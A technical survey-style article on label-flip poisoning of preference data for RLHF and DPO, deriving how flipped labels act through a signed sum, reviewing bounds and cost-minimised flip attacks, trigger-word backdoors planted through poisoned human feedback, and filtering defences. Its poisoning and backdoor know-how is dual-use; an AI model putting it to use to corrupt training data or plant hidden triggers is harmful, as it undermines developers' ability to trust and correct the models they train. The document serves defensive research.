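# Defences against corrupted training labels and their use in learning from preferences

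## Training labels, preference pairs and fixed features

Supervised learning fits a model to examples, each pairing an input with a training label, the answer the model should learn to give for that input. Almost any large data set contains wrong labels, because people misclick or misread the instructions, and occasionally somebody changes labels on purpose. Some defences delete suspicious examples or relabel them. Others change the training by taking a vote among many models fitted to altered copies of the data, correcting the loss function for an assumed error rate, or leaving out the examples that could do most harm if their labels were wrong.

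Most of these methods come from classification, where a label gives the category of an input, such as "cat" for an image or "spam" for an email. Developers of language models also depend on preference labels, which record which of two responses somebody preferred. Whether the defences still work on preference labels depends on how training uses them and on what counts as a wrong label.

### Label flips

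A label flip changes a two-valued label to its opposite and leaves the input unchanged. For example, a spam filter might be trained on 10,000 emails, each labelled "spam" or "not spam", with 200 of the labels wrong.

If the errors come from users who clicked the wrong button by accident, they are random flips. Each email independently has the same probability of a wrong tag, called the flip rate, which is 2% here. The errors land on newsletters, invoices and adverts alike, so they give little advantage to any one kind of message. Suppose instead that a pharmacy spammer controls some of the accounts and tags 200 of the pharmacy's own adverts as "not spam". These are targeted flips, which an adversary chooses to move the trained model in a particular direction. The number of errors is the same, but if the data set holds only 300 such adverts, the filter will probably learn to let them through.

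An adversary who can only flip labels has less freedom than one who can write new examples, because a flipper has to work with the comparisons already in the data. *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (Yang, Xu and Lai, 2026) treats the two attacks separately for this reason. Defenders usually don't know how many labels an adversary has changed, so they assume an upper limit, the flip budget K. In a later paper, *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (Yang, Xu and Lai, 2026), the defender has the possibly altered data and a value for K, but no list of the altered examples and no clean labels to check against. A guarantee that assumes K = 200 no longer applies if the adversary flipped 201 labels.

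### Collecting and using preference pairs

A preference pair consists of two responses to one prompt and a label recording which one someone preferred. Usually a language model writes both responses and a person picks one, but the details vary a good deal. Lv, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation*, had at least three experts judge each pair of research reports and took the majority vote. They deliberately paired good reports with each other because pairs with an obvious winner are less informative. For *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), participants compared answers to questions from their own ChatGPT histories on a five-point scale from "A much better" to "B much better".

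Three public data sets recur in experiments on flipped preferences:

- Stanford Human Preferences (SHP) comes from Reddit, where readers' votes on competing replies stand in for a hired labeller's choice.
- HH-RLHF, from Anthropic, holds crowd workers' choices between assistant replies, made with helpfulness or harmlessness in mind.
- UltraFeedback rests on scores that GPT-4 gave to responses from several models. Its "binarized" edition turns those scores into pairs.

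To learn from such pairs one needs an assumption about how a preference arises. The common choice is the Bradley-Terry model of 1952. It gives every response $a$ to a prompt $x$ a hidden reward $r(x,a)$ and sets the probability that a labeller prefers $a$ to $b$ at

$$P(a \succ b \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,a)}}{e^{r(x,a)} + e^{r(x,b)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,a) - r(x,b)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

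The logistic function $\sigma$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Equal rewards give a probability of 50%, a lead of 1 gives 73% and a lead of 2 gives 88%. The probability depends only on the difference between the two rewards, so adding the same amount to both doesn't change it. The reward scale therefore has no natural zero.

A reward model is a model that learns to estimate $r$ from preference pairs. Write $w_i$ for the preferred response in pair $i$ and $l_i$ for the other. Training looks for the $r$ that minimises the average of the losses over all $N$ pairs:

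$$L(r) = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log \sigma\big(r(x_i,w_i) - r(x_i,l_i)\big).$$

The loss on a pair is log 2, about 0.693, when the reward model scores both responses equally, and it falls towards zero as the preferred response's score rises above the other's. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers then train the language model to produce responses that the reward model scores highly, with a penalty for moving too far from the language model's starting version.

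Direct Preference Optimization, or DPO, skips the separate reward model. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, started from a known result: the language model that best trades reward against drift satisfies

$$r(x,a) = \beta \log \frac{\pi(a \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x).$$

Here $\pi(a \mid x)$ is the probability with which the model, or policy, writes $a$ in answer to $x$, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the frozen starting policy, and $\beta > 0$ sets the strength of the penalty. The awkward term $Z(x)$, a sum over all possible responses, depends on the prompt alone. It therefore drops out of the reward difference, and with it goes the need to compute it. Putting the rest into the reward-model loss gives the DPO loss for a policy $\pi_\theta$ with adjustable parameters $\theta$:

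$$L_{\text{DPO}}(\theta) = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(w_i \mid x_i)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(w_i \mid x_i)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(l_i \mid x_i)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(l_i \mid x_i)}\right).$$

Each log-ratio measures how much more likely the policy is to generate that response than it was at the start of training. The loss is lower when this increase is larger for the preferred response than for the other.

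### From a pair to a difference vector

Both losses become much simpler when the responses have fixed features. Suppose some procedure turns each prompt and response into a vector $\phi(x,a)$ before training begins, and the vector never changes afterwards. The reward model then has only a list of weights $\theta$ to learn, one per feature, and its reward is the weighted sum $r(x,a) = \theta \cdot \phi(x,a)$. For two responses $a$ and $b$ the Bradley-Terry probability becomes

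$$P(a \succ b \mid x) = \sigma\big(\theta \cdot \phi(x,a) - \theta \cdot \phi(x,b)\big) = \sigma(\theta \cdot d), \qquad d = \phi(x,a) - \phi(x,b).$$

The two feature vectors enter only through $d$, the difference vector of the pair. Let the label $y$ be +1 if the labeller preferred $a$ and −1 if the labeller preferred $b$. Because $1 - \sigma(z) = \sigma(-z)$, one expression covers both cases: the probability of the label is $\sigma(y\,\theta \cdot d)$. The training loss is then

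$$L(\theta) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log\big(1 + e^{-y_i\,\theta \cdot d_i}\big).$$

This is the loss of logistic regression, the standard linear method for two-class classification, with the difference vector as the input and +1 or −1 as the class. A set of preference pairs with fixed features is therefore formally an ordinary two-class data set, and any defence designed for a linear classifier will at least run on it.

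The model omits the usual intercept, a constant $c$ that would make the probability $\sigma(\theta \cdot d + c)$. A positive $c$ would make the model favour whichever response came first in the file, even if the two responses were identical. An intercept makes sense only if the two positions stand for different kinds of response. The logistic regression in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* includes one because one response in every pair drew on the user's stored memories and the other did not.

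When the order of the two responses is arbitrary, they can be swapped, which turns $d$ into $-d$. If the label $y$ also changes sign, the product $y\,d$ and the loss stay the same. Many data sets therefore always store the preferred response first, so all labels are +1 and there is no label column. A label flip in such a data set swaps the two responses, which reverses the difference vector.

For example, let the first feature be a score for factual accuracy and the second the length in hundreds of words. Response A has features (0.9, 0.2), response B has (0.4, 0.8), and the labeller preferred A. The difference vector $d$, A minus B, is (0.5, −0.6). With weights $\theta$ = (2, 0.5), the rewards are 1.9 for A and 1.2 for B. The difference of 0.7 equals $\theta \cdot d$ = 1.0 − 0.3 and corresponds to a 67% chance that a labeller prefers A.

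| How the pair is stored | $d$ | $y$ | $y\,d$ | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A first, A preferred | (0.5, −0.6) | +1 | (0.5, −0.6) | 0.403 |
| B first, A preferred | (−0.5, 0.6) | −1 | (0.5, −0.6) | 0.403 |
| A first, label flipped | (0.5, −0.6) | −1 | (−0.5, 0.6) | 1.103 |

DPO reduces to the same form if the policy is log-linear, meaning that its log-probabilities are linear in the fixed features apart from a normalising term. That term is the same for both responses and cancels. If the reference policy is also log-linear, with weights $\theta_{\text{ref}}$, the quantity inside $\sigma$ is $\beta\,(\theta - \theta_{\text{ref}}) \cdot d$ when A is the preferred response. DPO is then logistic regression on the same difference vectors, with the weights measured from $\theta_{\text{ref}}$ and scaled by $\beta$. A reference policy that is not log-linear adds an offset to each pair, but the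 offset changes sign when the responses are swapped, so it does not act as an intercept.

### Honest disagreement

The equations treat a preference label as a class label. The people who supply the labels give two reasons for caution.

A user who labels an email advertising counterfeit pills as legitimate has made a mistake, but when two people prefer different responses, we can't say that either is mistaken. Lv and colleagues had three experts judge each of 5,651 pairs of research reports. Two experts who judged the same pair agreed 71.4% of the time, and all three agreed on 57.8% of pairs. Fleiss' kappa, which corrects for the agreement expected by chance, was 0.428, where 1 is perfect agreement. It was higher for law and regulation (0.503) than for the arts (0.348). The reports in each pair were closely matched, which probably lowered these numbers, but similar levels of agreement had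 been reported before. *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) cites agreement of about 63% between Anthropic's researchers and the crowd workers for HH-RLHF, and 72.6% among labellers at OpenAI.

If the experts are interchangeable and each picks the more popular report with probability $p$, two of them agree with probability $p^2 + (1-p)^2$. An agreement rate of 71.4% then implies that $p$ is about 0.83, so about 17% of the individual labels go against the more popular choice. The share is higher if some pairs are closer than others. A defender who treated each of those labels as a flip would infer a flip rate of at least 17% in data that nobody had corrupted.

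Some of this dissent arises because people judge the same pair differently on different days. Ten participants in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* judged the same pairs again after three days and picked the same side in 68.0% of 75 comparisons. They were more consistent where they had first called one response "much better" (73.9% of 46 comparisons) than where they had called it "slightly better" (58.6% of 29). The Bradley-Terry model predicts this pattern, but with so few comparisons the gap could be chance. Other dissent depends on who is asked. Jha (2026), in *Whose Gold?*, studied a data set in which two experts and two crowd workers rated every pair. Even on the 2,885 pairs where each group agreed internally, the experts and the crowd workers picked opposite winners 9.2% of the time. Averaging over more crowd workers would not remove a difference like that. *Hidden Consensus* (2026) traces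 such splits to ambiguous wording, subjective reading and differing values, none of which is an error that a defence should correct.

The other reason for caution is that minority labels carry information which the learner needs. Solving the Bradley-Terry formula for the reward difference gives

$$r(x,a) - r(x,b) = \log \frac{p}{1-p},$$

where $p$ is now the share of labellers who prefer $a$. A split of 60 to 40 means a difference of 0.41, and a split of 90 to 10 means 2.20. Delete the ten dissenters as suspicious and the split becomes 90 to 0, for which the formula gives an infinite difference. The spam filter has no such problem. If ten people in a hundred tag the pill advert as "not spam", deleting their tags costs nothing and leaves the right answer standing.

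A few projects keep the split in votes on each pair. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) converts the votes into a fractional label and counts a tie as half a vote for each side. Lv and colleagues' majority vote discards the split, and a data set with one label per pair doesn't contain it. The learner can still recover some of this information by pooling single labels from similar pairs. If 70 of 100 pairs with nearly the same difference vector have the label +1, the fitted weights will give such pairs a probability near 70%. But random flips also add minority labels, and 30 labels of −1 among 100 similar pairs look the same whether they come from honest disagreement, flips or both.

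Checking labels against a second model does not easily show which ones are wrong. *When Data is the Algorithm* (2025) compared the labels of several preference data sets with the scores of a separate reward model, which in a fair number of cases scored the rejected response higher. In UltraFeedback, GPT-4 produced the labels, so a mismatch there is between two models and does not show which is wrong.

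### Where features are fixed and where they are not

In practice, features are fixed when developers freeze a large network and train only a small linear layer, or head, on its outputs. *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling* (2026) reports strong results from a linear head on frozen representations of images and text. Yang and colleagues set up their defence experiments the same way, passing prompts and responses from SHP, HH-RLHF and UltraFeedback through MiniLM, a small frozen sentence encoder, to get 384 features for each response.

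Features of this kind can lose the difference between two responses. For SHP, the encoder received the prompt followed by the response, cut off after 256 tokens (word pieces). Of the 160,000 training pairs, 35,256 had a difference vector of zero, presumably because a long Reddit post filled all 256 tokens and neither reply was included. The label on such a pair, right or wrong, cannot affect the weights.

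Features described as "fixed" can still depend on the labels. In *Multi-Head ProbeRM*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) first adapted a language model to 95,017 preference pairs with the Bradley-Terry loss, then froze it and fitted linear heads to scores from two other models. A flipped preference in the first stage could alter the features that every head uses. Flips could also affect the twelve features in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, which a language model proposed after reading a sample of the labelled pairs. The reduction to difference vectors treats the features as given, so it covers only flips that occur after the features are settled.

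The reduction also requires a linear head. The reward model in *OR Else* (2026) uses a frozen Llama network, but its head has a hidden layer and about a million parameters. So its score for a response is not a weighted sum of the features, and the difference between two scores depends on more than the difference vector.

Most reward models are even further from the simple case. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes the default design as a language model with a small linear head, and ordinary training changes the network under the head as well as the head itself. *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (Razin, Lin and colleagues, 2025) treats all of the network's parameters as trainable, and DPO normally updates the language model itself. Under such full fine-tuning, a pair's features and difference vector change during training, partly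 in response to the labels on other pairs. The effect of flipping the pair's label therefore changes too.

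## What one flipped preference label changes

DPO trains a policy by repeatedly moving its weights a little in the direction opposite to the gradient, the vector of slopes of the loss with respect to each weight. In their paper on attacks, Yang and colleagues proved that for a log-linear policy, whose features stay fixed, flipping one label adds the same vector to the gradient whatever the current weights are.

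### The shift in the gradient

Write $u = \theta - \theta_{\text{ref}}$ for the distance the weights have moved from the reference policy. The DPO loss on a pair with difference vector $d$ and label $y$ is $\log(1+e^{-z})$, where $z = y\,\beta\,u \cdot d$. The slope of $\log(1+e^{-z})$ is $\sigma(z) - 1$, so the pair contributes the gradient

$$g = \beta\,(\sigma(z) - 1)\,y\,d.$$

A flip turns $y$ into $-y$ and therefore $z$ into $-z$. Because $\sigma(-z) = 1 - \sigma(z)$, the gradient after the flip is

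$$\tilde g = \beta\,(\sigma(-z) - 1)(-y\,d) = \beta\,\sigma(z)\,y\,d.$$

Subtracting one from the other gives

$$\tilde g - g = \beta\,y\,d.$$

The weights appear only inside $\sigma(z)$, and those terms cancel. The same calculation works for a linear reward model, with $\beta$ = 1.

Take the pair from the earlier example, with $d$ = (0.5, −0.6), $y$ = +1 and $\beta$ = 1:

| $z$ | Gradient with the correct label | Gradient with the flipped label | Shift |
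|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (start of training) | (−0.250, 0.300) | (0.250, −0.300) | (0.5, −0.6) |
| 0.7 | (−0.166, 0.199) | (0.334, −0.401) | (0.5, −0.6) |
| 5 (pair already learned) | (−0.003, 0.004) | (0.497, −0.596) | (0.5, −0.6) |

Once the policy fits a preference pair well, the pair's correct label has almost no further influence on training. If that label were flipped at the same weights, the pair would contribute nearly its full vector to the gradient.

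The length of the shift, $\beta \lVert d \rVert$, does not depend on the label or the weights, so a defender can compute it before training, even from corrupted data. Yang and colleagues later used this to design trimming rules.

### Labels act through the signed sum

The constant shift suggests that the labels play a very limited part in the whole gradient. To see how limited, add up the losses over all pairs, as Yang and colleagues do, and include their penalty $\frac{\lambda}{2}\lVert u \rVert^2$ for moving away from the reference policy. The gradient is

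$$\nabla L = \beta \sum_i (\sigma(z_i) - 1)\,y_i d_i + \lambda u.$$

Now split $\sigma(z_i) - 1$ into $(\sigma(z_i) - \tfrac12) - \tfrac12$:

$$\nabla L = \beta \sum_i \left(\sigma(z_i) - \tfrac12\right) y_i d_i \;-\; \frac{\beta}{2}\sum_i y_i d_i \;+\; \lambda u.$$

The quantity $\sigma(z) - \tfrac12$ changes sign when $z$ does. A flip therefore reverses both $\sigma(z_i) - \tfrac12$ and $y_i$, and their product stays the same. The opening sum is equal to $\beta\sum_i (\sigma(\beta\,u \cdot d_i) - \tfrac12)\,d_i$, which contains no labels at all. The labels enter only through the signed sum

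$$S = \sum_i y_i d_i.$$

Two sets of labels with the same signed sum $S$ give the same loss, the same gradient at every point and the same fitted weights. With 384 features, $S$ has 384 coordinates, so 160,000 labels can affect the fitted weights only through those 384 numbers. Many sets of flips produce the same $S$, so nobody can work out from the fitted weights alone which labels an adversary flipped.

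Patrini, Nielsen and colleagues (2016) proved in *Loss factorization, weakly supervised learning and label noise robustness* that a linear classifier's training loss depends on the labels only through the average of each input times its label. The theorem covers any loss $\ell$ for which $\ell(z) - \ell(-z)$ is a constant multiple of $z$, including logistic loss and squared loss. It does not cover the standard hinge loss used in support vector machines, so a preference learner trained with hinge loss would depend on the labels in a more complicated way.

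Setting the gradient to zero shows what the signed sum does to the weights. Without the penalty, any finite minimum satisfies

$$\sum_i \big(2\sigma(\beta\,u \cdot d_i) - 1\big)\,d_i = S.$$

The term in brackets is the average label the fitted model predicts for pair $i$, a number between −1 and +1. Training therefore adjusts the weights until the signed sum expected under the model equals the signed sum in the data.

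### Random flips shrink the sum, targeted flips can turn it

Each flip subtracts $2y_i d_i$ from the signed sum. If the flips are random with rate $e$, the expected value of a label after flipping is $(1-e)y_i - e\,y_i = (1-2e)\,y_i$, and so

$$\mathbb{E}[\tilde S] = (1-2e)\,S.$$

A flip rate of 10% shortens the expected signed sum by 20% without changing its direction. At 50% the expected sum is zero, and above 50% it points in the opposite direction.

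The fitted weights follow this pattern only approximately. When the model's probabilities are near 50%, $\sigma$ is nearly linear, so without a penalty the weights shrink by about the same factor as $S$. When predictions are more confident, the curvature of $\sigma$ can also change the direction of the weights somewhat.

Targeted flips can change the direction of $S$. Suppose three pairs have difference vectors (1, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1), and all are labelled +1. Flipping the last pair's label changes the signed sum from (2, 1) to (2, −1). With $\beta$ = 1 and $\lambda$ = 1, the fitted weights, measured from the reference policy, change from (0.67, 0.40) to (0.67, −0.40). Training then makes responses that score high on the second feature less likely instead of more likely.

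If the flipped pair is instead chosen at random, the sum becomes (0, 1) in two cases out of three and (2, −1) in the other. The average, (2/3, 1/3), has the same direction as (2, 1), but neither individual outcome does. With only three pairs, a random flip can do as much damage as one chosen by an adversary.

The effect of random flips is more predictable in a large data set. For example, suppose 10,000 pairs have difference vectors of length 1 and a signed sum of length 2,000. Random flips at a rate of 10% change about 1,000 labels and reduce the sum's expected length to 1,600, with a typical random deviation of about 60. An adversary who chooses which 1,000 labels to flip can move the sum by as much as 2,000, enough to cancel it completely, if enough of the signed difference vectors point in its direction.

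### How many flips a target requires

An adversary usually wants a particular policy. Let $\theta^\dagger$ be its weights and $g^\dagger$ the gradient of the clean loss at $\theta^\dagger$. Training on the corrupted data ends at $\theta^\dagger$ only if the flips cancel this gradient, meaning that the vectors $\beta\,y_i d_i$ of the flipped pairs add up to $-g^\dagger$. Yang and colleagues assume feature vectors of length at most 1, so a difference vector has length at most 2 and one flip shifts the gradient by at most $2\beta$. The number of flips must therefore be at least

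$$\frac{\lVert g^\dagger \rVert - \varepsilon}{2\beta}.$$

Here $\varepsilon$ is the leftover gradient the adversary tolerates. The penalty guarantees that the loss has curvature of at least $m$ in every direction, so a leftover gradient of $\varepsilon$ puts the trained weights within $\varepsilon/m$ of the target.

Yang and colleagues note that a smaller $\beta$ weakens each flip, so cancelling a fixed $g^\dagger$ may take more flips. But the part of $g^\dagger$ that comes from the preference pairs also contains a factor of $\beta$, so lowering $\beta$ is not a dependable defence. The size of the data set matters more, because $g^\dagger$ is a sum over pairs and grows roughly in proportion to their number when new pairs resemble the old ones. For a fixed target, the bound is then a roughly fixed share of the labels.

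An adversary who can flip enough labels may still fail, because the attack also needs pairs that point in useful directions. In the three-pair example, no choice of labels gives a signed sum of (1, 1). Deciding whether a suitable set of flips exists is NP-hard in general, and Yang and colleagues use approximate methods to search for one.

They also give two conditions, either of which rules out every attack with at most $K$ flips on a given target. Let $V$ be the matrix whose columns are the shift vectors $v_i = \beta\,y_i d_i$. The spectral condition is

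$$\lVert g^\dagger \rVert - \varepsilon > \sqrt{K}\,\lVert V \rVert_2.$$

The spectral norm $\lVert V \rVert_2$ is the largest factor by which $V$ can stretch a vector. A vector of ones and zeros marking $K$ flips has Euclidean norm $\sqrt K$, so the combined shift cannot exceed the right-hand side. If many difference vectors point along a common line, $\lVert V \rVert_2$ is large and the condition is hard to meet.

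The coherence condition looks at pairs of columns:

$$(\lVert g^\dagger \rVert - \varepsilon)^2 > B^2\big(K + \mu K(K-1)\big).$$

$B$ is the length of the longest shift vector. The coherence $\mu$ is the largest absolute cosine between any two shift vectors. It is 0 if they are all at right angles to each other and 1 if at least two lie on the same line. Expanding the squared length of a sum of $K$ shift vectors gives $K$ terms of size at most $B^2$ and $K(K-1)$ cross terms of size at most $\mu B^2$. With $B = 1$, a hundred flips can therefore shift the gradient by at most 10 if $\mu = 0$ and by at most 100 if $\mu = 1$.

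Real preference data seem to have fairly high coherence, which makes the limit weak. Yang and colleagues measured a coherence of $\mu$ = 0.807 in a random subset of 401 pairs from SHP. This gives a limit of about 90, only slightly better than the 100 obtained by adding up lengths. A subset chosen for low coherence had $\mu$ = 0.263, which lowers the limit to 52.

A defender can compute both right-hand sides from corrupted data, because flipping a column's sign changes neither the spectral norm nor the absolute cosines. The gradient $g^\dagger$ is harder to obtain because it requires the clean labels. If neither condition holds, an attack may or may not exist.

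Yang and colleagues also flipped labels in SHP and retrained the policy. They took 50 pairs with fixed features from DistilBERT, a small language encoder, and flipped 7 at random. They used the policy trained on those flips as the target, and their search methods recovered the same 7 pairs. After retraining, the attacked policy was 0.224 from the clean one, measured by summed absolute differences in probability. The reported distance from the target was 0.012.

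The target was constructed to be reachable, so the experiment does not show that an adversary could reach any target they chose. The ratio of the two distances also overstates the attack's precision. The figure of 0.012 comes from separate runs, in which the distance hardly changed even when the search picked the wrong pairs.

### Cheaper flips and added pairs

An adversary who has found one set of flips may be able to get the same result with fewer. If two pairs have the same difference vector and opposite labels, flipping both leaves the signed sum unchanged, so the adversary can skip those two flips. *Cost-Minimized Label-Flipping Poisoning Attack to LLM Alignment* (Kusaka, Saito and colleagues, 2025) works out how far the number of flips can be reduced this way.

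They let the adversary change the probability of each label and treat the victim as minimising the expected loss. Let $\Delta$ list the changes in probability that some existing attack makes, and let $\Phi$ be the matrix whose columns are the difference vectors. Any other list of changes $\zeta$ with

$$\Phi\zeta = \Phi\Delta$$

produces the same reward function, provided that the probabilities stay between 0 and 1. In terms of the signed sum, the two attacks have the same expected $S$. Finding the cheapest $\zeta$ is a convex optimisation problem, which standard software can solve.

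Kusaka and colleagues bound the minimum cost from both sides. Let $P\Delta$ be the part of $\Delta$ that affects $\Phi\Delta$, with everything that $\Phi$ maps to zero removed. Every valid $\zeta$ satisfies $\zeta \cdot P\Delta = \lVert P\Delta \rVert_2^2$, so the total change in probability is at least

$$\frac{\lVert P\Delta \rVert_2^2}{\lVert P\Delta \rVert_\infty},$$

where the denominator is the largest absolute entry of $P\Delta$. Their upper bound never exceeds the cost of the original attack and can be much lower when the pairs far outnumber the features. In synthetic tests, savings appeared once there were about five times as many pairs as features. Adding features never makes a given reward function cheaper to reach, because the signed sum then has more coordinates to match.

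On real data, the method of Kusaka and colleagues reduced the number of flips moderately. They started from an existing attack that flips 5% of the labels to make a language model write longer responses. Their method needed 8% to 13% fewer flips on PKU-SafeRLHF, a safety data set with 73,907 pairs, and 20% to 30% fewer on HH-RLHF, which has 160,800 pairs. It gave no reduction on a small data set where the features outnumbered the training pairs. Part of the reduction on HH-RLHF came with a weaker attack: for one model, Phi-3.5-mini, the average increase in length fell from 55% to 27%. The theory requires fixed features, but these experiments trained the whole language model, so the features were not fixed.

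In *Policy Teaching via Data Poisoning in Learning from Human Preferences*, Nika, Nöther and colleagues (2025) studied an adversary who adds new pairs to a clean data set. They assume the adversary can write a pair with any difference vector. They prove upper bounds on the number of added pairs the attack needs, and these bounds grow linearly with the size of the clean data set. For RLHF with single responses and a small penalty, the bound is roughly 7 times the number of clean pairs times the length of the target weight vector.

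Yang and colleagues cite this as showing that the number of pairs an adversary needs to add is proportional to the size of the data set, but the theorems prove less than that. An upper bound doesn't rule out an attack with fewer pairs. The lower bound for DPO subtracts the size of the clean data set, so for a large data set it can be negative, in which case it rules out nothing. Nika and colleagues also find that DPO becomes less susceptible relative to RLHF as the target gets further from the reference policy, although they compare a lower bound for one method with an upper bound for the other.

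### Mislabelled data in trained language models

Experiments on full language models at first gave more reassuring results. *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback* (Rando and Tramèr, 2023) simulated annotators who added a secret trigger word to some prompts in HH-RLHF and marked the more harmful response as better. The simulated annotators aimed to produce a model that behaves safely unless the trigger appears. They edited prompts as well as labels, so the experiment tests more than label flips.

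Altering 0.5% of the data reduced a 7-billion-parameter reward model's accuracy on prompts with the trigger word from 73% to 43%, without reducing its accuracy on ordinary prompts. Such a small share was probably enough because no clean pair contained the trigger, so no correct labels offset the flipped ones. Choosing the pairs with the largest gap in harmfulness gave no clear advantage over choosing at random.

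The effect rarely carried over to the language model. After reinforcement learning, the model gave harmful responses to the trigger only when about 5% of the data was corrupted, or 3% with a second pass of training or a single harmful topic. Rando and Tramèr called RLHF "surprisingly robust" and suggested that because it copes with frequent disagreement between annotators, it may also cope with some deliberate mislabelling. Another reason they gave is that annotators label only the reward model's training data, and during reinforcement learning the reward model scores new responses that the adversary has not chosen.

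Later experiments found that DPO, which has no separate reward model, is easier to poison. *Is poisoning a real threat to LLM alignment?* (2024) reports that poisoning 0.5% of the data was enough to plant behaviour activated by a trigger in a DPO model. Without a trigger, the attack took about 25%, even when the attacker chose which pairs to corrupt. Reported percentages are therefore hard to interpret without knowing whether the attack used a trigger.

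Sanderson, Wang and colleagues (2026) partly confirmed the robustness of RLHF in *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training*. In a small Qwen model, corrupting 5% of the preference data alone had little effect after reinforcement learning, whereas corrupting 2% fully compromised DPO. But attacks succeeded when they also corrupted the data for supervised fine-tuning, the earlier stage in which a model learns to imitate example responses, even though neither corruption worked alone. Rando and Tramèr's main runs had also included corrupted examples in fine-tuning. They say their attack also works with clean fine-tuning data, which is hard to reconcile with the newer result, though the models and training details differ. Either way, testing each stage separately can make a training process look safer than it is.

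### Policies that are not log-linear

The constant shift and the fixed signed sum both depend on the log-linear form. For a general policy, let $q_i(\theta)$ be the difference between the two log-ratios in the DPO loss. Yang and colleagues show that a flip then shifts the gradient by

$$\beta\,y_i\,\nabla q_i(\theta).$$

For a log-linear policy, $\nabla q_i$ is $d_i$, but for a neural network it depends on the current parameters, so a defender cannot compute the shift once in advance. The loss may also have several minima, in which case cancelling the gradient at a target does not ensure that training ends there. Yang and colleagues have since tried their defences on small nonlinear policies.

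Part of the derivation survives. Because $\log(1+e^{-z})$ equals $\log(2\cosh(z/2)) - z/2$, and the hyperbolic cosine is the same for $z$ and $-z$, the labels enter the DPO loss of any policy only through

$$\sum_i y_i\,q_i(\theta).$$

Random flips still multiply the expected value of this sum by $1-2e$ at every $\theta$, but the sum is now a function of all the parameters, and no fixed vector summarises it.

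Adjustable features may also make an attack easier. With fixed features, the adversary must match every coordinate of the signed sum. In the worst case that Kusaka and colleagues consider, the network can adapt its features so far that the adversary has to match only one number. They call this case conservative because such features may not exist, and training may not settle on them even if they do.

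## Removing suspicious examples

Flipped labels stay in the training file, so the most direct defence is to find and delete them. A filter scores how suspicious each training example looks, deletes the highest-scoring ones and leaves the rest for training. Security researchers call this data sanitization.

Deleting flipped pairs only partly repairs the data, even when the filter makes no mistakes. Flipping a pair's label changes its contribution to the signed sum from $y\,d$ to $-y\,d$, and deleting the pair brings that contribution to zero, which undoes only half of the change. This hardly matters for a few scattered pairs. But if an adversary flipped most of the pairs that compare a cautious answer with a reckless one, even a perfect filter would leave the model with little data on that choice. Deleting a correct pair by mistake also does harm, since it moves the signed sum half as far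 as flipping the pair would.

### What filters measure

| Filter | Score | What it removes | What the defender needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Class centre | Distance from the average input with the same label | Examples far from the centre of their class | Cut-offs, and centres that the adversary has not moved |
| Training loss | Loss under a model fitted to all the data | Examples with the highest loss | An estimate of the number of wrong labels |
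| Influence | Estimated change in held-out loss from deleting the example | Examples whose deletion would lower that loss | Held-out examples with correct labels |
| Confident learning | Prediction of a model that did not train on the example | Examples for which the model confidently predicts another label | Errors too scattered to mislead the models that make the predictions |

The best-known class-centre rules come from Steinhardt, Koh and Liang (2017), in *Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks*. Let $\mu_+$ and $\mu_-$ be the average inputs of the two classes. The sphere rule keeps an example $(x,y)$ if

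$$\lVert x - \mu_y \rVert \le r_y,$$

and the slab rule keeps it if

$$\lvert (x - \mu_y)\cdot(\mu_y - \mu_{-y}) \rvert \le s_y.$$

The sphere rule measures distance in every direction, whereas the slab rule measures only the position along the line joining the two centres. The cut-offs $r_y$ and $s_y$ can be set, for example, to discard 30% of the data.

A loss filter fits a model to all the data, deletes the examples with the highest loss and fits again. Iterative trimming repeats this cycle because a model fitted to cleaner data should rank the examples better. *Label Sanitization against Label Flipping Poisoning Attacks* (Paudice, Muñoz-González and Lupu, 2018) describes a version for linear regression in which the defender must estimate the number of poisoned points beforehand.

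Influence filters ask how each example affects performance on other data. Measuring this directly for every example is slow on a large data set, as Paudice and colleagues point out, so later methods estimate the effect without retraining. Let $g_i$ be the gradient of example $i$ at the fitted weights, $H$ the matrix of second derivatives of the total loss, and $G$ the gradient of the held-out loss. Deleting example $i$ moves the weights by about $H^{-1}g_i$, so the held-out loss changes by about $G \cdot H^{-1} g_i$. For a preference pair with fixed features, this is

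$$-\beta\,\big(1-\sigma(z_i)\big)\,y_i\,(H^{-1}G)\cdot d_i.$$

A negative value means that deleting the pair should help. With 384 features, $H$ is only a 384-by-384 matrix, and one calculation of $H^{-1}G$ works for every pair, so speed is not a serious obstacle.

Northcutt, Jiang and Chuang introduced confident learning in *Confident Learning: Estimating Uncertainty in Dataset Labels* (2021). The defender splits the data into several parts and predicts the labels in each part with a model trained on the others. The threshold for each class is the average probability that the models assign to that class among the examples labelled with it. An example is considered probably mislabelled if the predicted probability of a class other than its given label reaches that class's threshold.

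### Results in classification

Steinhardt and colleagues studied an adversary who adds new points to a clean data set, with any features and labels, to raise the overall error rate. The victim applies the sphere and slab rules and then trains a support vector machine. The two tasks were telling handwritten 1s from 7s (13,007 images) and telling dogs from fish (1,800 images, each represented by 2,048 fixed features from a pretrained network).

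When the defender knew the true class centres, none of the attacks the researchers tried on these images raised the test error above 4%, even when the adversary added points equal to 30% of the clean data. The researchers calculated approximate upper limits on the test error under any attack of that size, which were 7% for the digits and 10% for the dogs and fish. These limits assume that the filter deletes no clean examples the model needs, which is harder to justify when the labels are preferences.

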